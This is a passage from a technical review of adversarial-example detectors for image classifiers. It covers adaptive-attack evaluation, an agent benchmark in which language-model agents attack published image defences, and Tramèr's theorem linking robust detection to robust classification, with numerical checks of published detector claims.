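This test comes close to the standard above, with an attacker who has full knowledge, a joint measure of success, a fixed false positive rate, three datasets and released code. But the attacker's true success rate is probably higher than measured. All three ℓ∞ attacks follow gradients similarly, so their similar results are weak evidence that no better attack exists. The test also allowed only one wrong label per image, whereas an attacker who would accept any of the nine could try them all.

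A month earlier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, had tested a different detector less convincingly. GraphRectify is designed for detectors that read a classifier's inner layers, which stop working when the owner replaces the classifier. It summarises four stages of the classifier as points in a graph, links them by similarity, and learns which graphs indicate an attack. For a new classifier, it keeps the part that reads the graph and trains only small adjustments that make the new features resemble the old ones.

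The attacker again knew both the classifier and the detector, and the budget was 8/255. The AUROC averaged 0.877 over three datasets, three changes of classifier and four attacks, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Here too, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report neither an unaware attack for comparison nor detection at a fixed false positive rate.

The results for the separate attacks suggest that the search was poor. One-step FGSM lowered the AUROC to 0.836, PGD with 20 steps to 0.874, and an attack with 100 steps only to 0.912, although a longer search should find images that are at least as hard to detect. The attack probably wasted some of the perturbation on making wrong answers more confident instead of evading the detector, because it gave both goals equal, fixed weights and the classification loss keeps rising with confidence in a wrong answer.

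The verifier's AUROC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 under PGD is lower than GraphRectify's headline figure but more trustworthy.

### AI agents as testers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could fully evaluate a defence, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly reports that people usually test an image defence by writing attack code specifically for it. Weak tests persist partly because few people have the skill to do this. Agents built on language models can now do some of the work.

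*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of published image defences, including detectors, and 24 simplified versions from a teaching course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to produce attacked versions of the images within a standard budget. It succeeded if accuracy fell below half its clean value. The table combines these results with newer ones from the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

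| Agent | Published defences broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The agents often failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 published defences, and in 20 of its 40 failures it never got the defence to run in a usable form. No agent in the first study broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. In other cases, misleading gradients stopped the agents, and Carlini and colleagues report that the agents never found a proper fix.

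An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the cheapest, and at its success rate it cost about $4 for each defence broken, so a research group could afford to run an agent against its own detector many times before publication. The models in the table are more than a year old, and current ones can probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that repeatedly proposed, tested and revised attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although that work did not involve images.

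If an agent breaks a detector, the designer learns of a weakness with very little effort. The designer learns much less from a failed attack, since the agent may just have been unable to run the code.

### Attackers who know less

A designer can fairly reply that few real attackers have full knowledge of the detector. A company can keep its detector's weights private, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test images in private and send only those that pass, while an attacker without one has to risk an alarm. If each attacked image has a 57% chance of passing, the chance that five in a row pass is 6%. A service that closes an account at the first alarm would therefore stop most attackers who need several successes.

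This argument is weaker for detectors built on public encoders such as CLIP, because the attacker already has most of the parts. Secrecy also did little to protect dropout, because attacks made on one network usually fooled another. If a detector is useful because it makes attacks harder, its designers should measure how much harder, as Chen and colleagues did for stateful detection by counting the accounts an attacker would lose. Many detectors have also been protected by the expertise needed to break them, and cheap AI agents may make that expertise cheaper.

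### Reading a detection paper

Five questions help to judge a reported result:

- Were the attacks strong? FGSM alone proves little. The paper should use several iterative attacks and show that they become more successful with more steps and larger budgets.
- Did the attacker know everything about the detector and aim at its score? A near-perfect result in such a test deserves suspicion, because a theorem links robust detection to robust classification, which remains difficult.
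- Does the paper give the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection together, at a fixed false positive rate of 5% or less?
- Did the detector work on several datasets, including photographs larger and more varied than MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images?
- Did the researchers release their code and trained models? By reading the code, other people found the errors in the cats-and-dogs experiment and the missing step in the PGD attack of Hu and colleagues.

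## Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting tampering in an image and working out what the image showed before are closer in difficulty than they look. A detector that works against every perturbation up to size ε could be used to build a classifier that is equally robust up to size ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. A reader can therefore judge a surprising detection result by comparing the classifier it implies with the best known classifiers.

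### Robust accuracy with detection

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as a single system, f, which takes an image and returns either a class or a rejection. Let x be a clean image whose true class is y, and let d be the distance in the chosen norm. The system is robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- f(x) = y, so it accepts the clean image and classifies it correctly.
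- For every image x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, f(x̂) is either y or a rejection.

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean images on which f meets both conditions. Suppose f misclassifies 60 out of 1,000 clean images and rejects another 40. For 300 of the remaining 900, some perturbation within the budget makes f output a wrong class instead of rejecting. The robust accuracy with detection is then 600/1,000, or 60%. A system that rejects everything scores 0%, because it fails the condition on clean images. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so it meets both conditions only when it classifies every x̂ correctly, and the share of images where it does so is its robust accuracy.

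### The theorem and its proof

If f has a robust accuracy with detection of 60% at a distance of 8/255, the theorem gives a classifier g with a robust accuracy of at least 60% at 4/255. Given an image z, g works as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f returns a class, return that class.
2. If f rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and return the class that f gives it.
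3. If there is no such image, return a random class.

Suppose f is robust at distance ε on a clean image x of class y, and an attacker can change x into any image z within distance ε/2 of x.

If f accepts z, it must return y, because z is within ε of x and f accepts no image that close with a wrong class. If f rejects z, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and f accepts x. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first. By the triangle inequality, which holds that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

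d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and since f accepts it, f must give it the class y. In every case g returns the right class. This holds for each image on which f is robust, so g's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least f's robust accuracy with detection at ε. g's clean accuracy is also at least f's, because g returns f's class whenever f accepts an image, and f's rejections of clean images already count as errors.

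A one-dimensional example shows why the guarantee stops at half the distance. Suppose images are points on a line, with a clean image of a cat at 0. The system f accepts points from −3 to 3 as "cat", rejects all other points within a distance of 8, and accepts the point 9 as "dog". It is therefore robust on the cat at ε = 8. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, g searches from 0 to 8, where f labels every point it accepts "cat". If the attacker moves it to 5, g searches from 1 to 9 and may return "dog".

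Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can handle errors. A simple code sends 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid word into the other, but can correct only one. If one bit flips, 000 might arrive as 010, which is still closest to 000. If two bits flip, it might arrive as 110, which is invalid but closer to 111. In this analogy, a clean image corresponds to a valid word, and the perturbation corresponds to the flipped bits.

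The search makes g impractical. At a distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10^2,931 candidates. Any accepted image would do, and a gradient search might find one much sooner, but it is not guaranteed to succeed.

### From a classifier back to a detector

Conversely, a classifier g that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a system that is robust with detection at distance ε. The system accepts an image z if g gives the same class to every image within ε/2 of z, and rejects it otherwise.

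Suppose g is robust on a clean image x of class y, meaning that it assigns y to every image within ε/2 of x. The new system then accepts x. Let z be any image within ε of x, and let m be the midpoint between them, which is within ε/2 of both. Then g assigns y to m. If the system accepts z, g assigns the same class to z and to every image within ε/2 of z, including m, so that class must be y.

Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof works only if the midpoint exists. For the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, it exists if pixel values can be fractions, but it might not if they must be whole numbers. For example, no whole number is within a half of both 0 and 1.

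Building a detector this way lowers clean accuracy. The system accepts a clean image with the right class only if g is robust on it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. If a classifier is right on 94% of clean images and 75% of attacked ones, the resulting detector accepts and correctly classifies only 75% of clean images. The theorem in the other direction involves no such loss of accuracy.

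Together, the two results make robust detection and robust classification equivalent, apart from the factor of two and the computing time. Known limits on classifiers therefore also apply to detectors, provided the limits hold regardless of computing time, since the classifier g is allowed to be slow. For example, Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. The same trade-off applies to detectors at a distance of 2ε. Tramèr's text gives ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.

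### Checking published claims

Few detection papers report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can often work out a lower limit:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean error + false positive rate + false negative rate)

The false negative rate is the share of attacked images that the detector misses. The formula holds because the system can fail on an image in only three ways: the classifier gets the clean image wrong, the detector rejects the clean image, or an attack gets past the detector. Some images may fail in more than one way, so the true figure can be higher than the formula gives. The attack must be the strongest possible, or the measured false negative rate will be too low.

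Tramèr applied the formula to a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 4, its clean error was 5%, its false positive rate 20% and its false negative rate 19% under an adaptive attack. The formula gives 100% − (5% + 20% + 19%) = 56%. By the theorem, someone could use the detector to build a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. On MNIST, the budget was 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could distinguish from a clean input.

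Tramèr repeated the exercise for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one available for comparison. The table lists the eight tested on CIFAR-10. "Invariant checking" looks for unusual activity in a classifier's layers. Miller and colleagues published their detector in 2019. The last column uses more recent classifiers.

| Detector | Norm and ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2, 2022 | Limit from newer classifiers |
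|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant checking | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% | at most 95.8% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% | at least 75.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% | at most 75.3% |
| Generative classifiers | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% | at most 75.3% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% | at most 86.1% |
| Feinman and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% | at most 86.1% |
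| Miller and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% | at most 86.1% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% | at most 86.1% |

Tramèr describes all 12 implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but the margins vary widely. The margin is seven percentage points or less for three of them, including the one implied by Feinman and colleagues' detector. The formula gives a lower limit, so the true margins may be larger.

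The check can raise doubts about a claim but can't confirm it. The claim in *The Odds are Odd* passed because it implied a classifier less robust than the best one known, but Tramèr and colleagues had already found an attack that the paper's detector never caught.

### Why a slow classifier would still be a surprise

Tramèr argues that a lack of computing time had not been what held robust classifiers back, so an implied record is meaningful even though the implied classifier has unlimited time. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that in a simple artificial task, a robust classifier needs more training data than an ordinary one, however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so its failures on new images do not come from an inability to fit the training data.

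The classifier g needs no additional data. It uses the detector unchanged, and its only extra computation is a search it runs on each input image. If a detector's reported results are right, its designers have in effect found a way to make a classifier robust by using more computing time, though they don't claim this. Tramèr thinks the results are more likely to be wrong, especially since many of the detectors apply simple statistical tests to a network's features.

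More recent theory slightly weakens this argument. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that a defence that computes more after it receives the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Their proof concerns generative tasks, where a model produces new content instead of choosing a class, and it relies on several cryptographic assumptions. It shows that more computing time can improve robustness in principle, but not that it does so for image classifiers, let alone by the 46 points that Raghuram and colleagues' detector would require.

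### Detectors that come with a proof

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison, because they compute a proof for each image that no perturbation within the budget can make the system fail, so later attacks cannot lower their reported accuracy. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By the converse result, it can be turned into a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. A practical certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had reached 37% at that distance. When both distances are doubled, the classifier has 33% and the practical detector 32%.

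Tramèr takes the close match as evidence that, with current techniques, a detector can withstand perturbations about twice as large as a classifier can. The match rests on only two pairs of numbers, and the theorem did not require them to match. A slow method can certify any robust classifier by testing every image within the perturbation budget, so a large gap between fast and slow certified methods would not have been surprising.

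A certified classifier also gives a practical version of the slow detector. The owner rejects an image whenever the proof fails. The proof sometimes fails even when the classifier is robust on the image, so this version rejects more clean images than the slow one would.

### Repeating the check with newer classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, so some claims that once looked implausible might now be credible. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report almost the same robust accuracy, 74.97%, with 95.76% on clean images. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they reach 86.06%. They trained a large network on real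 and computer-generated images, and found that using a larger network and five times as much training raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 71.3% to 75.0%. More training computation therefore seems to help, at least when there is plenty of generated data.

These figures seldom match the distances in Tramèr's table, but they still set limits, because robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows. If no known classifier exceeds 75.3% at 8/255, none exceeds it at 10/255 or 13/255, so the Mahalanobis and generative detectors still imply a record robust accuracy. Asymmetrical adversarial training does too, because 90% is higher than the best classifier's robust accuracy at a smaller ℓ2 distance. The 96% for invariant checking is higher than either new classifier's accuracy on clean images, though a classifier trained for very small perturbations might do better. These limits don't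 show whether the remaining three ℓ2 cases imply a record.

For a new detector on CIFAR-10, the simplest comparisons are at twice the standard budgets. Robust accuracy with detection above 75.3% at an ℓ∞ distance of 16/255, or above 86.1% at an ℓ2 distance of 1.0, would imply a record-breaking classifier. Results from the most common test, at 8/255, have to be compared with a classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255. The best current classifier's accuracy at that distance must lie between 75.3% and 93.6%, so it is unclear whether a detection claim in that range would imply a new record.

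### The layer-inconsistency detector

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent detector in enough detail to try the check. The detector is based on the assumption that an attack strongly disturbs a classifier's features in only a few layers. It measures this disturbance with two scores that need only clean images for training.

For the recovery score, small networks learn to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. If e₁, …, e_n are the squared errors for n layers, ē is their average, and s is the list of errors rescaled to add up to 1 with the softmax function, the score is

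RT = (log n − H(s)) · log ē

Here H is the entropy. The first factor is 0 when all the errors are equal and largest when one layer accounts for nearly all of the error.

The output score uses up to six slight alterations of the image, chosen during training to barely change the predictions on clean images. It measures how much the output changes relative to the features, and gives more weight to uncertain predictions. The detector converts both scores to a standard normal scale based on clean images, squares them and adds them. Because of the squaring, an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one. An image at the 97.5th percentile on one score and the median on the other gets 1.96² + 0² = 3.84.

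Against attacks that ignored the detector, the AUROC on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 classifier was 0.9999 for AutoAttack and 0.96 for Square Attack. Yun and colleagues then ran a PGD attack, with a budget of 8/255, that raised the classification loss and lowered the combined score at the same time. The detector was set to flag 5% of clean images. Among images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the attack either failed to fool the classifier or was detected on 20.7% to 23.4%, depending on how much weight it gave to evasion.

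This figure overstates robust accuracy with detection because it leaves out clean images that the system misclassifies or rejects. If the classifier has a clean accuracy of a, the attack fails on a share r of the images it classifies correctly, and the detector flags a share q of clean images, then robust accuracy with detection lies between a·r − q and a·r. For a clean accuracy of 93%, which is typical of this kind of network, and the lowest r of 20.7%, that is between 14% and 19%. The theorem then implies that there is a classifier with at least 14% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is unremarkable.

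Flagging 25% of clean images instead of 5% raised r to at least 44.5%. But the extra rejections count as errors, so robust accuracy with detection would be between 16% and 41%, and it is unclear how much the system gains.

Yun and colleagues also measured how much the attacker's two goals conflict. Among 1,000 successful attacks, the direction that most increased the classification loss and the one that most lowered the recovery score had a median cosine of −0.76. By the linear approximation used earlier for adaptive attacks, avoiding any rise in the recovery score would make the required ℓ2 change about 1.5 times as large, so the attack would be harder but still possible.

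The result was very different with an adversarially trained classifier. The attack failed on 93.3% to 93.6% of images when the detector flagged 5% of clean images. If that classifier's clean accuracy is 85%, robust accuracy with detection is between 74% and 79%, and a higher clean accuracy would raise both limits. The best classifiers already achieve at least 75.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, so the theorem does not rule out this claim. For the claim to be true, though, a modest network would have to match the best classifiers.

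These figures also call for caution because the attack may have been too weak. Flagging 20% of clean images instead of 5% raised the lowest of them by only 0.1 points, while the same change raised the lowest figure for the detector alone from 20.7% to 38.2%. This suggests that the classifier resisted most of the attacks by itself. Yet the most robust classifier in Bunzel's list keeps only 80% of its correct answers under AutoAttack at the same budget. Lowering the detector's score may have used up too much of the perturbation, leaving too little to fool the classifier.

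### What the theorem leaves open

Detection can still be useful under the theorem. The classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so its accuracy at 8/255 was between the two. A detector could in principle reach 79% at 8/255 without implying a more robust classifier than this one, which would be a gain of up to 20 points over classification alone. The theorem does not establish whether anyone can build a fast detector that does this.

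A paper's measurements can be accurate even if its detection claim implies an implausibly robust classifier. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and a detector may well catch 95% of PGD images, as reported. The theorem, however, concerns every perturbation within the budget, and Tramèr treated the published rates as estimates of worst-case performance.

The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, where an attacker can change the pixels in one small area as much as they like. The size of a patch is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels in it, which is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. If one small patch is in the top left corner of an image and another is in the bottom right, each change is small, but no small patch covers both. The proof fails here because it needs to combine two short distances into a bound on the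 total.

The equivalence also depends on the task being classification. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that for some generative tasks, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than correcting the model's output with extra computation.

The definitions also assume that the system judges one image at a time and that its answer depends only on that image. This implies, although Tramèr does not discuss it, that the theorem does not directly cover batch tests or stateful detectors. A batch test gives no verdict on a single image for the search to use, and a stateful detector may accept an image but later reject it because of what arrived in between. One could apply the proof to a whole batch treated as a single large input, but the resulting classifier would need the whole batch, and there are no established records for such classifiers to compare it with.
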